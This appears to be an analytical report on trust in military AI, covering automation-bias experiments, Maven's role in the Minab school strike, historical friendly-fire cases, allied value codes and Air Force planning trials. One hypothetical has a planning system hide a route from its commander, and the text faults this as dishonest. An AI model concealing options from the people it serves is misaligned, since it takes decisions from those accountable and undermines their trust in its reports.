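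Each cadet worked alone, so nobody had to disagree with a captain, and a wrong answer killed nobody. Danger could make people check a machine more carefully or make them glad to hand over the decision, and a 12-minute survey can't show which. Kahn and colleagues would like to repeat the experiment with sergeants, officers from other services and officers in mid-career or later, who may be more or less prone to either error. They also point out that an army can cause the same mistakes by ordering its people to trust an algorithm more than it deserves. Training against bias wouldn't prevent those mistakes, because they would come from following the order.

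The cadets also had no chance to get used to a machine that was nearly always right. Kahn and colleagues cite a 2016 review in which people made more automation-bias errors with consistently accurate automation than with automation whose accuracy varied. The West Point algorithm was wrong about half the time and came with a new description every few rounds, so the cadets had little reason to become complacent. An officer who has watched a system identify 500 aircraft correctly may check the next one much less carefully than the cadets did.

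## Trusting AI in wartime targeting

The West Point cadets judged one pictured aircraft at a time. After the United States and Israel went to war with Iran on 28 February 2026, US staffs used an AI-enabled system called Maven to prepare real strikes very quickly. One strike on the first day hit a primary school. Maven's role in that strike is still disputed, and some people who have blamed the system or its users have claimed more than the evidence supports.

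### From sensor data to a proposed target

The Maven Smart System, made by the software company Palantir, combines data from satellites, drones, radars and intelligence reports to find possible targets. The commentary *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* (2026) reports that the Pentagon gave the system long-term status in March 2026 by making it a formal "program of record". ABC17 News describes a demonstration by Cameron Stanley, the Pentagon's chief digital and AI officer, in which the software identified possible targets and moved them into a "workflow" for military leaders to consider. Stanley said this had previously taken eight or nine separate systems.

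In *Trusting AI*, an Army War College study, Pfaff, Lowrance and colleagues (2023) divide targeting into four phases. The unit they observed used AI mainly in the second phase. They expected its use to spread, and by 2026 it had. The Arms Control Association's *AI Plays Major Role in the War on Iran* reports that Maven helped identify the most important targets and choose weapons to attack them.

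| Phase | What the software can do | What people do |
|---|---|---|
| Decide | Sort intelligence about what might be worth attacking | Commanders set priorities and limits |
| Detect | Predict whether an object is in an image, and where | Staff check the result and propose a target |
| Deliver | Suggest a weapon | A commander approves the strike |
| Assess | Help estimate the damage | Staff judge what the strike hit |

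Defense One (2026) notes that US policy requires people to select every target. An officer can meet that requirement by selecting a target after a day's study or after a glance at a list.

Targets also reach the list by different routes. An algorithm has to detect a moving vehicle in sensor data, while a building often comes from a database in which an intelligence agency has recorded what the site is. On either route, the software can work correctly and still put forward the wrong target, because it may detect a vehicle without identifying who is inside, or repeat a label that someone wrote ten years ago.

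Something like the first case may have happened in Syria in 2019, during the raid on the Islamic State leader Abu Bakr al-Baghdadi. Shabibi (2026), in *When the U.S. Military Implemented AI, Civilian Deaths Rose*, reports that Maven detected a vehicle that US personnel had missed, and that the ground commander then called in an attack. The attack killed two men and blew off the right arm of a third, who said they were farm labourers on their way home. The US military rejected his claim of harm. Maven had correctly detected a vehicle, but the detection did not show whether its occupants were a threat. Shabibi reports no evidence that the commander would have acted differently if a person had spotted the vehicle.

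### How an airborne corps came to rely on it

The US Army's 18th Airborne Corps was an early user of this kind of targeting. During one of its Scarlet Dragon exercises in 2020, its commander, Lieutenant General Erik Kurilla, asked, "How do I trust this system?" Pfaff and colleagues watched the exercises for two years to find an answer. The corps had gone directly to private companies for data and algorithms, tried them on targets far behind the front, and fitted them into its existing procedures. Kurilla later led Central Command, the US headquarters for the Middle East.

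The corps seems to have adopted the technology because it saved labour, not because it was more accurate. According to Kahn and colleagues, twenty people using Maven performed about as well as a targeting cell in the 2003 invasion of Iraq that had needed more than 2,000. Air Force Times repeats Pentagon figures, published in 2024, that Maven identified about 60% of objects correctly, compared with 84% for human analysts, and fell below 30% in bad weather. These figures are too old to describe the system used in Iran, but they show that a staff can have good reason to use a machine that is less accurate than its own analysts. A mediocre detector is useful if it searches images that nobody would otherwise have opened, provided that someone has time to throw out its mistakes.

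Pfaff and colleagues set several conditions for trust. The system has to work at least as well as people working alone, achieve its purpose consistently, and act for reasons its users can understand. Users also need to know the setting where they are using it, what they are trusting it to do, and how it takes in and gives out information, and they must be able to audit its data. A classifier that has learned to recognise tanks in the desert will probably make mistakes when snow covers part of a tank, so commanders should watch it work in similar conditions before deciding how much control to give it. Some of this knowledge lies with vendors outside the Army, who do much of the work of running and maintaining the systems.

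The study also sets a condition about values, but for the soldiers: the people the Army serves must be able to trust it to use AI in their interests and in keeping with their values. Diedrich and colleagues instead propose judging the machine's own conduct by the Army Values. Without AI, Pfaff and colleagues write, trust depends on soldiers' abilities, their respect for the law of armed conflict, and whether they can be held to account. With AI, it also depends on whoever maintains the data and protects the system from tampering. Judging the people involved rather than the machine seems more workable for a targeting system, where a clerk who fails to update a record can matter more than anything the algorithm does.

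### The campaign against Iran

O'Connor (2026) writes in *How Trump's Iran war was betrayed by AI* that US and Israeli forces struck more than 1,000 targets in the first 24 hours with Maven's help. The White House counted more than 13,000 US targets in the first 38 days, or about 340 a day, according to the Arms Control Association. Admiral Brad Cooper, Kurilla's successor at Central Command, said in March that "advanced AI tools" were helping leaders make decisions faster than the enemy could react. Futurism, citing a *New York Times* report, says Maven also worked with Claude, the Anthropic model at the centre of the company's dispute with the Pentagon.

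US commanders clearly used AI on a large scale, but it is harder to say how much they depended on it. *America's AI War Has No Civilian Stop Rule* claims that Maven supported almost all of 13,500 US strikes, but it links to a Reuters story dated 20 March, only three weeks into the war. The number of targets struck also doesn't show how many of Maven's proposals the staff rejected. A staff that rejected a third of them would be using Maven quite differently from one that rejected one in a thousand.

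Counting targets may also be a poor measure of performance, because Maven could have done everything its users asked without bringing the war closer to an end. Steven Feldstein, a former US official, told O'Connor that leaders had confused speed and scale with victory. By July, Cooper had reportedly told Washington that the target list was mostly exhausted, but in November Iran was still attacking US forces and oil tankers.

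### The school at Minab

The school was in the southern city of Minab, beside a base of Iran's Islamic Revolutionary Guard Corps. A UN fact-finding mission counted 157 dead, including 123 children, and concluded that two US cruise missiles had hit the building, according to EconoTimes' *Petraeus Says He Believes Human Made Final Call in AI-Assisted Minab Strike* (2026). Iranian state media put the death toll at 168. Naharnet's *UN-backed experts cite possible US war crimes in Iran strikes* (2026) reports that the mission found "reasonable grounds" to believe the strike was a war crime. The US government has not formally accepted responsibility. The Philadelphia Inquirer (2026) quoted President Trump as saying in June, "I don't think it was us." The Pentagon had not released its investigation by 26 November.

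The best-supported cause is an outdated record. The building once belonged to the base, but someone fenced it off between 2013 and 2016. Just Security lists other changes, including three public entrances, a sports field painted on the asphalt, and blue and pink walls. According to preliminary findings reported in KSL's *US strike likely hit a school in Iran due to outdated intelligence*, the Defense Intelligence Agency's data still described the site as military, and Central Command used that data to create the target coordinates. Chennamkulath (2026), drawing on Bloomberg's reporting, writes in *How an AI-assisted 'Kill Chain' led to the Minab school strike* that some analysts had noticed the changes, but nobody entered them in the main targeting database. A July letter to the defence secretary, published by the Office of Senator Tim Kaine (2026), cites reports that one analyst had raised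 concerns as early as 2019.

Accounts of AI's part in the Iran school strike changed between March and September. In March, according to Gizmodo, unnamed officials told the *New York Times* that AI was an "unlikely" cause, although the military was still investigating the possibility. The same month, *Humans — not AI — are to blame for deadly Iran school strike* (Albergotti, 2026) reported that former officers and people familiar with the campaign blamed humans. In September, Bloomberg's sources in the internal review gave Maven a larger role. According to EconoTimes' summary, they said that Maven included the site in its recommendations for the first day and that some Central Command staff trusted those recommendations too much.

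These accounts conflict less than they seem to. Maven could have recommended the school because the database labeled it a military site, while people were responsible for the database and for approving the strike. In that case, Maven passed on the false label as it would have any other, and there is no evidence that it malfunctioned. One could still fault its design, since a system with access to current imagery might have compared the label with the painted sports field.

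It is harder to establish that the staff trusted Maven too much. Bloomberg's unnamed sources may well be right, but they were judging their colleagues' state of mind. CNN's sources gave a different explanation in a report carried by KEYT, saying that senior commanders had bypassed warnings that the intelligence was badly out of date, for "expediency". The New Arab's *US ignored intelligence warnings before deadly Minab school strike, report reveals* (2026) says the warnings were built into the Pentagon's platform for developing targets. If so, software had flagged the problem and people overrode it, which is nearly the opposite of automation bias.

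Both accounts could be true of different people. A commander might have waived the warnings while an officer further down assumed that anything on the list had passed a check. Defense One concluded more broadly in March that the strike showed Maven was moving targets along faster than people could validate them. That is plausible, but a bad result alone can't prove it, because people can also miss an outdated label when the process is slow. Investigators would need to establish who saw which warning, how long they had, and what they would normally have checked.

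Central Command, the Pentagon's Maven office and Palantir have since made dozens of changes to the system, according to The Yeshiva World's *TARGETING OVERHAUL* (2026). Maven can now re-examine the intelligence behind a target, flag inconsistencies, and help analysts judge whether a building is civilian. It still cannot correct the official databases. More flags should help if the main problem was that nobody noticed the school, but much less if commanders had seen warnings and gone ahead.

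### The *Vincennes* and the Patriots

On 3 July 1988 the US cruiser *Vincennes* shot down an Iranian airliner over the Persian Gulf, killing all 290 people aboard. People cite the case as an example both of a crew trusting its computer too much and of a crew ignoring it. Kahn and colleagues take the second view, writing that the ship's Aegis combat system correctly identified the aircraft as civilian but that the crew, under extreme stress, rejected the identification.

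The US Navy's inquiry, led by Rear Admiral William Fogarty, supports part of that. The ship's recordings showed an aircraft climbing steadily in a commercial air corridor and sending a civilian transponder code. But crew members told the captain that it was descending towards them, and one reported a military code associated with F-14 fighters. The inquiry concluded that Aegis had worked as designed, and that stress and an unconscious distortion of the data may have played a major role. However, Aegis supplied only the aircraft's height, speed and signals. It didn't identify the aircraft as an airliner, so the crew had no correct identification to reject.

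The record therefore fits "ignored correct data" much better than "trusted the machine too much". If the crew had trusted their displays, they would have believed that the aircraft was climbing. But the case is a poor example of algorithm aversion, because nothing in the inquiry suggests that they doubted the machine. They were in a gunfight with Iranian boats and had about seven minutes between the airliner's take-off and the launch. Intelligence had led them to expect trouble from the air, and they seem to have seen what they expected. The altitude was also missing from the ship's large displays, so officers had to look for it on a smaller one.

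The Patriot losses of 2003 are a better example of excessive trust, though much of that trust came from the army that trained the crews. The British inquiry into the lost Tornado found that the Patriot's software had classified the aircraft as an anti-radiation missile, a weapon that homes in on radars. The rules for recognising such missiles were too broad, and the Tornado's identification signal wasn't working. The battery also lacked its full communications equipment, so the crew couldn't see the wider picture of air traffic. They had about a minute to decide and believed a missile was heading for them. Their training had stressed reacting quickly and engaging early.

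A minute is hardly enough time to question a classification with no second source, though it is enough to decide whether to press a button. The crew had been drilled not to wait, but the inquiry thought that if they had waited, the system would probably have reclassified the Tornado as its course changed.

A later review by the Defense Science Board, which advises the Pentagon, pointed to a mismatch between how Patriot worked and the war it was used in. Its designers had prepared for heavy missile attacks, and it ran largely automatically. In 2003 it engaged few missiles, while coalition aircraft flew about 41,000 sorties. If the chance of mistaking a friendly aircraft for a missile had been only 1 in 20,000 per sortie, about two such mistakes would still have been expected over the campaign. A crew could have seen the system work correctly every day and been unable to learn from experience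 alone that those settings were too dangerous.

### Lavender and the accepted error rate

The dispute over Lavender, software the Israeli army has used in Gaza to search for suspected militants, is mainly about how many such mistakes to accept. In April 2024, *+972 Magazine*, citing unnamed intelligence officers, reported that the army had accepted an error rate of about 10% and that officers often spent about 20 seconds checking a name. The army denied using AI to identify terrorists. Kahn and colleagues think the reports of checks lasting seconds were probably wrong, and that Lavender's use reflected the level of confidence commanders had chosen to accept.

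If they are right, the most important decision was where to set the threshold for listing someone, and it was made before any officer looked at a name. With an error rate of 10%, a list of 10,000 people contains 1,000 who don't belong on it. A stricter threshold would keep many of them off the list, but it would also leave off more militants. An officer reviewing a single name can catch a particular mistake but can't change that tradeoff. An accuracy test can't determine the right threshold either, because that depends on how many innocent people a commander is willing to endanger, which is a value judgment.

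### How speed, procedure and command produce reliance

Pfaff and colleagues explain how the need for speed alone can lead people to rely on machines. Both sides go through the same targeting cycle, and whoever finishes first has the advantage. Machines are faster than people, so targeting "disposes humans to rely on the machine", even at extra risk. An officer may think the machine mediocre and still use it because working without it would be too slow.

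Suppose twenty officers have a 12-hour shift in which to review 1,000 proposed targets. If each target needs one reviewer, they have about 14 minutes for each. Checking whether a building has changed use might take an hour, so the officers could do that for at most 240 targets. They would have to pass or reject the other 760 mostly on the record in front of them, whether they trusted it or not. Software that draws up the list faster wouldn't help, because the checking would take just as long.

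Procedure can also change how much officers rely on an AI without changing how much they trust it. An officer with a vague doubt about a target and no time to investigate will usually let it through if targets go forward unless someone objects. The same officer will hold it back if someone must first confirm it against a recent image. The records would show higher reliance under the first rule.

Commanders influence both the time available and the rules. *The U.S. Built a Blueprint to Avoid Civilian War Casualties* (Allam, 2026) reports that the Trump administration ended a programme for reducing civilian harm in 2025, lowered the level of authority needed for lethal force, and broadened the categories of target, while the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, made "lethality" a priority. The programme had called for mapping where civilians were before an attack. Bloomberg, as summarised by EconoTimes,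 reported that civilian-harm specialists didn't assess the Minab site and linked their absence partly to staff cuts. They might not have caught the error, but because their job is to look for civilians, they would have had a better chance of noticing a playground than staff filling a strike list.

All this weakens the assurance that a human makes the final decision. Oliverio (2026) reported in *AI military targeting may move faster than humans can authenticate, critics warn* that witnesses at a September hearing told Congress human approval may not be enough. Approval is meaningful only if the person can find out that the proposal is wrong and can refuse it without severe consequences.

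Larry Lewis, who has advised the US government on civilian harm, told O'Connor that the biggest risk is whether "anyone checks the answer afterwards", whoever made the decision. He added that militaries rarely ask for features in AI tools that would prevent civilian harm, so they don't get them. Calibrated trust also depends on this checking, because staff who never learn which buildings they hit wrongly can't learn when to doubt their target list. After journalists investigated the 2019 strike in Syria, the Pentagon opened a second review but never released the results.

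## How trust standards differ among services and coalition partners

The staff who used Maven against Iran worked under US commanders and US rules. In a coalition headquarters, a British, Canadian or Australian officer may read the same screen but answer to another government, with its own code of values and rules on AI. These codes and rules clearly differ, but it is much harder to say whether the officers would judge a machine differently, because researchers have seldom given military personnel from two countries the same test.

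### What each force lists

The US Army has seven Army Values, and the other US services have shorter lists. *What are the core military values* sets out the values of the three British services. A British team wrote this training card with the Defence Science and Technology Laboratory (Dstl) for developers of military AI. The Australian list comes from *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, an article from the Australian Army's research centre.

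| Force | Written values |
|---|---|
| US Navy and US Marine Corps | Honor, courage, commitment |
| US Air Force | Integrity first, service before self, excellence in all we do |
| US Space Force | Character, connection, commitment, courage |
| US Coast Guard | Honor, respect, devotion to duty |
| British Army | Courage, discipline, respect for others, integrity, loyalty, selfless commitment |
| Royal Navy | Courage, commitment, discipline, respect, integrity, loyalty |
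| Royal Air Force | Respect, integrity, service, excellence |
| Canadian Armed Forces | Loyalty, integrity, courage, excellence, inclusion, accountability, plus three ethical principles and eight professional expectations |
| Australian Defence Force | Service, courage, respect, integrity, excellence |

The lists of values vary by type of service almost as much as by country. The Royal Air Force and the US Air Force both name integrity, service and excellence, and they share more words with each other than with their own countries' armies. The Australian list adds courage to the Royal Air Force's, but it also covers soldiers and sailors. Only Canada lists accountability, which is hard to apply to a machine because a machine can't lose its command or go to prison.

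A force may hold a standard that its list of values doesn't name. The US Navy doesn't list integrity, for example, but its sailors would presumably treat a lie as a failure of honor. Two forces can also use the same word for different behaviour. To rate an AI system under each code, researchers would have to ask instructors what each value looks like in practice, as Toumbeva and colleagues did for one US Army battalion.

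A code of values also does not show how a force's members behave. Boshuijzen-van Burken, Baker and colleagues, in *The Influence of Vision AI on Ethical Decision-Making in Military Contexts*, cite a 2020 inquiry that found credible evidence that Australian personnel had unlawfully killed 39 civilians or prisoners in Afghanistan. The inquiry implicated 25 people but stressed that most of the special forces soldiers sent there had served honourably. A reader who knew only the force's stated values could not have predicted how those 25 would treat a prisoner, or how they would respond to a machine that advised restraint.

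### Canada's ranked principles

Canada's code, *Trusted to Serve*, makes trust its central idea. According to the Canadian Armed Forces' *The Importance of Trust*, people in uniform build trust through character, the ability to live consistently by a set of values and principles, and competence, the professional skill that brings success "time and again". A failure of either can quickly erode trust.

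This is nearly the same as Wood's division between moral trust and performance trust, except that Canada has made both parts official. According to the code, both are needed because commanders decide with incomplete knowledge, little time and heavy moral pressure, and in those conditions "competence alone is insufficient". If Canadians applied this standard to an AI teammate, an excellent record of finding targets would meet only part of it.

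The Canadian Armed Forces divide their code into 17 elements. The three ethical principles and six military values mainly concern character. The eight professional expectations, which mainly concern competence, are duty, accepting unlimited liability, fighting spirit, leadership, discipline, teamwork, readiness and stewardship. Unlimited liability means that members accept they may die in service. A machine can't accept this, so it would not fully meet even the part of the code that deals with competence, however well it performed.

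The code is distinctive because it ranks its ethical principles. Respecting everyone's dignity comes first, putting Canada ahead of oneself second, and obeying lawful authority third. The US Army's seven values are unranked, which is partly why recruits couldn't say whether loyalty to a friend outweighed loyalty to a drill sergeant. The Warrior Ethos does set a priority, as soldiers promise always to put the mission first. Its contrast with the code is easy to exaggerate, because US soldiers must also obey the law of war and the promise is mostly about perseverance.

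The first Canadian principle applies in combat, to enemies as well as civilians. The Canadian Armed Forces admit that this looks like a paradox in an organisation that exists to threaten or use force. They answer that a soldier may have to kill someone who threatens the lives of others, but only in accordance with Canadian and international law. So the principle doesn't forbid an attack that puts civilians at risk, and it gives no figure for how much risk is acceptable.

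The code also treats character as changeable. A person can become more or less courageous, and failure is an accepted part of learning, though members should know when they are there to learn and when they have to perform. The US pilots who saw themselves as parents of an immature machine reasoned in much the same way. For software, an army could separate learning from performing fairly cleanly by forgiving errors in a simulator and counting them against the system once it is in service.

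### A route the commander never sees

Suppose a convoy has to reach a company that the enemy has surrounded. A planning system finds two routes. The northern one takes 40 minutes but runs past a crowded market, where the enemy will probably attack the convoy. The southern one takes two hours and avoids the town. Lawyers would allow either. The system shows the commander only the southern route.

A Canadian officer could defend the choice of route by citing the ranking, which puts respect for the dignity of all persons first, since the people in the market are at risk. But the surrounded soldiers are persons too, and some may die in the extra 80 minutes. The ranking puts dignity above obedience but gives no way to weigh one group's lives against another's. The system's actions are also hard to reconcile with accountability, because it took the decision away from the person who will have to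 answer for it, and with integrity, because it hid something.

The British Army's code gives the officer six values but doesn't rank them. Respect for others favours the people in the market, while loyalty favours the surrounded company. Discipline and integrity both count against a subordinate who conceals an option from a commander. The system might have been credited with courage if it had objected openly to the northern route, but it kept quiet. So the British officer would find the choice of route harder to defend than the Canadian would, and both would struggle to defend the system's silence.

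If the system showed both routes, recommended the southern one and explained that the northern one would endanger the market, most of the objections under both codes would disappear. The British training card calls for roughly this behaviour: decision-support tools should "flag potential conflicts between actions and military values" and support professional dissent. If the northern route were unlawful, the codes would agree even more closely, because Canada's third principle covers only lawful authority and British soldiers learn to challenge unlawful orders.

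The same design is therefore better under both codes, which differ mainly in how the worse one would be rated. A commander who later learned about the hidden route might well trust the system more to protect civilians but trust its reports less. These conclusions are interpretations of codes written for people. To learn whether Canadian and British officers judge the system differently, researchers would have to present the same case to both groups.

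### Rules for using a system

Defence ministries have written rules, separate from any ethos code, governing whether a unit may switch a system on. These rules differ in how binding they are.

| Document | Date | What it asks for |
|---|---|---|
| Britain's JSP 936 | 2024 | Qualified staff, systems that users can understand, evaluation throughout a system's life |
| Canada's defence AI strategy | 2024 | Documented reasons for giving AI a part in human decisions, traceable results, clear responsibility |
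| US ethical principles for AI | 2020 | AI that is responsible, equitable, traceable, reliable and governable |
| Australia's *A Method for Ethical AI in Defence* | 2021 | A way for project teams to find ethical risks, with clear lines of human responsibility |
| NATO's principles of responsible use | 2021 | Lawfulness, responsibility and accountability, explainability and traceability, reliability, governability, bias mitigation |

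Britain's JSP 936 (Joint Service Publication 936), a directive for the whole of British defence, is the closest of these documents to a rulebook. The Ministry of Defence's *Laying the Groundwork* (2025) describes it as setting out policy in more detail than the earlier principles. *What does "trust" mean in relation to AI systems?* summarises JSP 936 as requiring people who work with AI to be suitably qualified and experienced, and to understand how a system behaves and where it fails. A British unit could therefore be unable to use an approved system because nobody there has had the training. The ministry has also had a panel of outside experts, including critics, advising it on AI ethics since 2021.

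Canada's strategy contains more promises than rules. *Ethics, Safety, and Trust*, the chapter by the Department of National Defence and the Canadian Armed Forces, called in March 2024 for ethical, security and technical concerns to get "equal billing". It committed the department to writing ethics principles and a risk framework. Projects must also use Gender-based Analysis Plus, the government's method for checking how a policy affects different groups of people. Comparing a British requirement with a Canadian plan to write requirements may make Britain look stricter than it is.

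The Canadian chapter also predicts that members' willingness to use AI, especially in battle, will depend on their confidence in its safety and ethics. If that is right, they would use a system with poor ethics less, even when it worked well. The experiments with unethical teammates offer some support, but participants could not choose to work without the teammate.

NATO's six principles cover Britain, Canada and the United States, but not Australia, which isn't a member. They overlap heavily with the five American principles. Only NATO's list names lawfulness and explainability separately, but US forces have legal duties anyway, and the American term "traceable" partly overlaps with "explainable". According to *The Profession of Arms in an AI-Enabled World*, both sets require that people be able to deactivate a system that behaves in unintended ways. A shared framework may matter to users,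 since senior US officers gave higher ratings to systems under international regulation. But allies who agree that AI should be "reliable" may still set different thresholds, such as 95% and 99%.

US policy on weapons goes beyond the five principles. The 2023 revision of the Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires designs that allow "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". This is less strict than requiring a person to approve each shot, though Defense One reported in 2026 that US policy has people select every target. General principles also leave each administration wide discretion. None of the five mentions civilian harm, so the Trump administration could end a programme for reducing it in 2025 without contradicting them.

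The article on the profession of arms argues that the Australian Army still needs to specify in doctrine where a human decision is non-negotiable, and proposes the moment when a weapon takes effect on people. It gives the example of Australian artillery, which lets a computer calculate firing data but requires someone to check the result by hand, against maps and safety limits, before the guns fire. This procedure keeps most of the computer's speed while making the check independent of the computer.

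In Britain, RUSI argued in 2022 that insisting on "meaningful human control" was no longer an adequate way to create trust, because AI will spread through so much of a headquarters that controlling the technology alone won't prevent misuse. It wanted armies to change their training, careers and command structures as well, and considered trust in the surrounding organisation harder to achieve than trust in a model's outputs. RUSI's view differs from the Australian article's partly because RUSI was considering staff work, while the article is about lethal decisions. The decisive error at Minab was in a database long before anyone fired, which suggests that staff work and lethal decisions are hard to separate.

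### What the Australian cadets did

Evidence about people's judgement is much more limited than the documentary evidence. The Australian Army's research centre published the experiment with mock AI labels mentioned in the discussion of West Point, and Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues give the fuller account. Of the 81 cadets, 31 came from the Air Force, 27 from the Army and 23 from the Navy. Each cadet watched 12 clips of about 20 seconds. In each clip, a stranger produced either a weapon or a harmless object, and the cadet decided whether to shoot.

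In August 2024, 54 of the cadets watched clear video. When the labels made no difference, the researchers suspected that the cadets could see too well to need labels, so they darkened and blurred the clips and tested the other 27 in September. In clear video, the cadets decided correctly 79% of the time with correct labels, 78% with no labels and 76% with wrong ones. In blurred video, they did slightly better with wrong labels (72%) than with correct ones (69%) or none (67%). None of these differences was statistically significant, but the blurred round had only about 108 decisions for each kind of label, so it could easily have missed a real difference of ten percentage points.

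Cadets thought the labels affected them more than the results show. In the blurred round, they reported that a wrong label had hurt their decision in 45% of cases and that a correct one had helped in 38%. Many also said they stopped trusting the AI once they caught its first mistake. That was sensible here because half the labels were wrong, so the AI was no better than chance.

Boshuijzen-van Burken and colleagues write that the cadets tended to hesitate before shooting, but their statistical model suggests the opposite. When the figure wore military clothing, the video was clear and the label was wrong, the model estimates that cadets correctly shot someone with a rifle 94% of the time but correctly spared someone with a camera only 32% of the time. The camera had an unusual shape, and most cadets evidently mistook it for a weapon.

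The claim about hesitation depends on two figures for the clear video. The paper reports that cadets decided correctly 96% of the time when they should have held fire and 69% of the time when they should have shot. If half of the clips showed a weapon, as the balanced design implies, those figures would give an overall score of about 83%, but the cadets scored 78%. The figures do fit that score if 96% is how often cadets were right when they chose to hold fire and 69% is how often they were right when they chose to shoot. On that reading, they shot about 42% of the unarmed people in clear video and just over half of them in blurred video. The paper's prose also reverses its result on gender, since in its model cadets decided correctly slightly more often when the stranger was a man.

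If this reading is right, the cadets badly needed help telling a camera from a rifle, and the AI in the experiment was too unreliable to give it. The cadets also remained very confident when they were wrong. A label that was right 95% of the time might have saved many of the people with cameras if the cadets had believed it over their own eyes, but the experiment can't show whether they would have.

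### Whether the studies can be compared

Neither these cadets nor the ones at West Point showed much automation bias, but the tasks were too different for a comparison. At West Point, cadets gave a first answer before they got the advice, so the researchers could see whether it changed anyone's mind. The Australians saw the label from the start and answered once.

The Australian study and Lushenko's survey of senior US officers are both conjoint experiments, but Lushenko's officers rated descriptions of systems, while the Australian cadets decided whether to fire. A rating of .68 and a hit rate of 78% therefore couldn't be meaningfully compared even if every participant had come from the same country. The cadets were also much younger and lower in rank than the war college officers.

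*AI Won’t Replace the General* (2025) draws on earlier literature and on interviews with defence practitioners, legal experts and people who lead the adoption of AI. It identifies the limits of the technology, legal accountability and the role of private companies as the main difficulties in bringing AI into British battlefield command. It also predicts that AI will change command posts and even how soldiers see their profession. Interviews like these can show what people worry about, but not how common a worry is among British officers or whether it is more common among them than among American officers.

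A Finnish survey comes closer to the American results. In *Officers' Perceptions on Cyberwarfare Enhanced with Artificial Intelligence*, students of Finland's General Staff Officer Course in 2023 and 2025 strongly supported using AI for demanding military tasks as long as a human stayed "on the loop", supervising the system and able to step in. Senior US officers similarly trusted shared control more than full autonomy. This hints that officers in different countries want much the same thing, though the Finns were judging whether a use of AI was acceptable, while the Americans were judging how far they trusted it.

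In Horowitz and Kahn's nine-country survey, people in Australia, Britain and the United States did the same task, but they were civilians, and Canada wasn't included. Giving the survey's aircraft pictures to cadets at Sandhurst, Canada's Royal Military College and the Australian academy would be cheap and would reveal more about national differences than further comparisons between codes.

British and American scientists have tested more directly whether values affect trust. Dstl's *Military medics trial AI for the battlefield* describes a collaboration with DARPA, the Pentagon's research agency, on what would make medics hand over high-stakes decisions to an AI. The UK Defence Journal's *AI tested to support battlefield medical decisions* explains that the researchers first assessed each participant's priorities in simulated mass-casualty scenes in October 2025. Some medics, for example,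 care most about saving the greatest number of lives, while others give more weight to patients' later quality of life or to who the patients are. The researchers then set up some AI systems to match the participant's priorities and others to differ from them. Participants reviewed the decisions of these AI "lead medics" and said whether they would trust them enough to delegate.

This design addresses the main question about military AI better than most, because many triage cases have no agreed right answer. In those cases, a medic who prefers the AI with matching priorities can't simply be choosing the more accurate one. Participants didn't learn until afterwards that the lead medic was an AI, which keeps prejudice for or against machines out of their answers. But this means the trial measures trust in a decision-maker with certain values, and medics who knew it was a machine might answer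 differently. The AI matched each individual's priorities, not those of the British Army or the Royal Air Force. If matching does increase trust, an army will have to decide whether it wants an AI that matches each medic's priorities or one that follows a common standard that some medics disagree with.

### Allied planners in Las Vegas

The US Air Force has had allied personnel work with AI in a series of trials called the Decision Advantage Sprint for Human-Machine Teaming (DASH). In the third trial, in September 2025, American, Canadian and British operators worked with seven software teams at an unclassified site in Las Vegas. Six of the teams came from industry and one from the Air Force, according to Henley's official account, *Human-machine teaming in battle management*.

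The software generated courses of action, which are sequences of steps to achieve a commander's goal. The problems ranged from familiar ones, such as planning an air strike or finding new bases for aircraft after an attack on their home bases, to odder ones, such as protecting a disabled navy ship adrift at sea. The tools accounted for risk, fuel, timing, routes and the mix of forces, and produced plans in under a minute. The Air Force judged 97% of the best tool's plans viable and tactically valid. People working without the tools took about 19 minutes, and 48% of their plans met the same standard.

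That gap is impressive, but some of it comes from how the Air Force set up the trial. In Breaking Defense's *Air Force says AI tools outperform human planners in ‘battle management’ experiment* (2026), Colonel John Ohlund, who directed the work, said he had deliberately taken operators outside their normal training and put them under stress. They had about 20 pages to read beforehand and an hour to work on the problems. One operator was an enlisted airman with two years' training and no experience of electronic warfare. The company behind the best tool had cleaned all the data in advance and adjusted every spreadsheet so its software could read it.

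The comparison is also between the best machine and typical people. Even if all seven tools were equally good, one would still score highest by luck, and Henley gives no scores for the others. A fairer test would compare the best tool with the best human team, or the average tool with the average team, on new problems. Ohlund said that none of the six companies' tools was ready for operational use, and that producing courses of action is only one of 13 steps towards a plan a force can carry out.

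Henley reports that the operators' trust "steadily increased" as they worked. The evidence is what participants said. First Lieutenant Ashley Nguyen, a US participant, started out sceptical but came to see the AI as a good starting point, calling some of its plans "about 80% solutions". That is well-calibrated trust, because she trusts the AI with a first draft and leaves the rest to people. Captain Dennis Williams of the Royal Canadian Air Force praised the partnership and said the next war could not be won without machine teammates and allies.

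None of this shows whether operators from the three countries trusted the tools equally. Henley reports no before-and-after ratings, no count of how often operators rejected a plan, and no breakdown by country. The article also came from a public affairs office, which would be unlikely to quote an operator who hated the software. Because operators from all three countries worked on the same problems with the same tools, the researchers could easily have compared them by recording which plans each operator accepted and why.

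Speed creates its own problem for trust. Shephard Media's *US Air Force DASH 2 experiment compares AI and human judgement* reports that in the previous trial, in August 2025, machines took less than ten seconds and produced 30 times as many options as teams without AI. Suppose a staff would have written three plans and now receives 90. Even if 97% are valid, two or three are not, and someone has to find those before a commander chooses a plan. Because the staff didn't write the plans, it would be relying on a score rather than its own knowledge of each one.

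In May 2026 the Air Force ran a larger trial that combined three AI tools from different companies. One identified objects, one matched weapons or sensors to them, and one wrote plans. DefenseScoop's *Air Force, Space Force combine multiple AI tools* describes it as the first in the series with active participants from another US service, the Space Force. So Canadians and Britons had taken an active part before the Space Force did. One air battle manager said his team could now finish five or six tasks in the time that one used to take. Ohlund said early results again showed much faster decisions and more options. The Air Force hoped to bring in the other US services later.

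Chaining tools together makes it harder to know what to trust. If three tools were each right 97% of the time and their errors were unrelated, all three would be right only about 91% of the time. An allied officer who saw a bad plan might blame the planning tool when the first tool in the chain had misidentified a ship.

### Why one ally's approval may not satisfy another

In 2003, a US Patriot battery shot down a British Tornado, killing its two British airmen. The US had approved the system, and the battery used American settings and an American-trained crew. An ally that flies inside another country's automated defences depends on them as much as their operators do, without having tested them or chosen their settings.

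Legal duties are one reason for allies to make their own checks. Britain, Canada and Australia are parties to the first Additional Protocol to the Geneva Conventions, which requires each state to decide whether a new weapon would be lawful for it to use. The United States isn't a party, though the Pentagon reviews new weapons under its own policy. All three allies have joined the treaty banning cluster munitions, but the United States has not. If a planning tool proposed using these weapons, the same plan could therefore be valid for an American crew and illegal for a British one. If 97 plans in 100 passed the US Air Force's test and ten of those depended on a weapon that Canadian forces may not use, a Canadian commander could use only 87.

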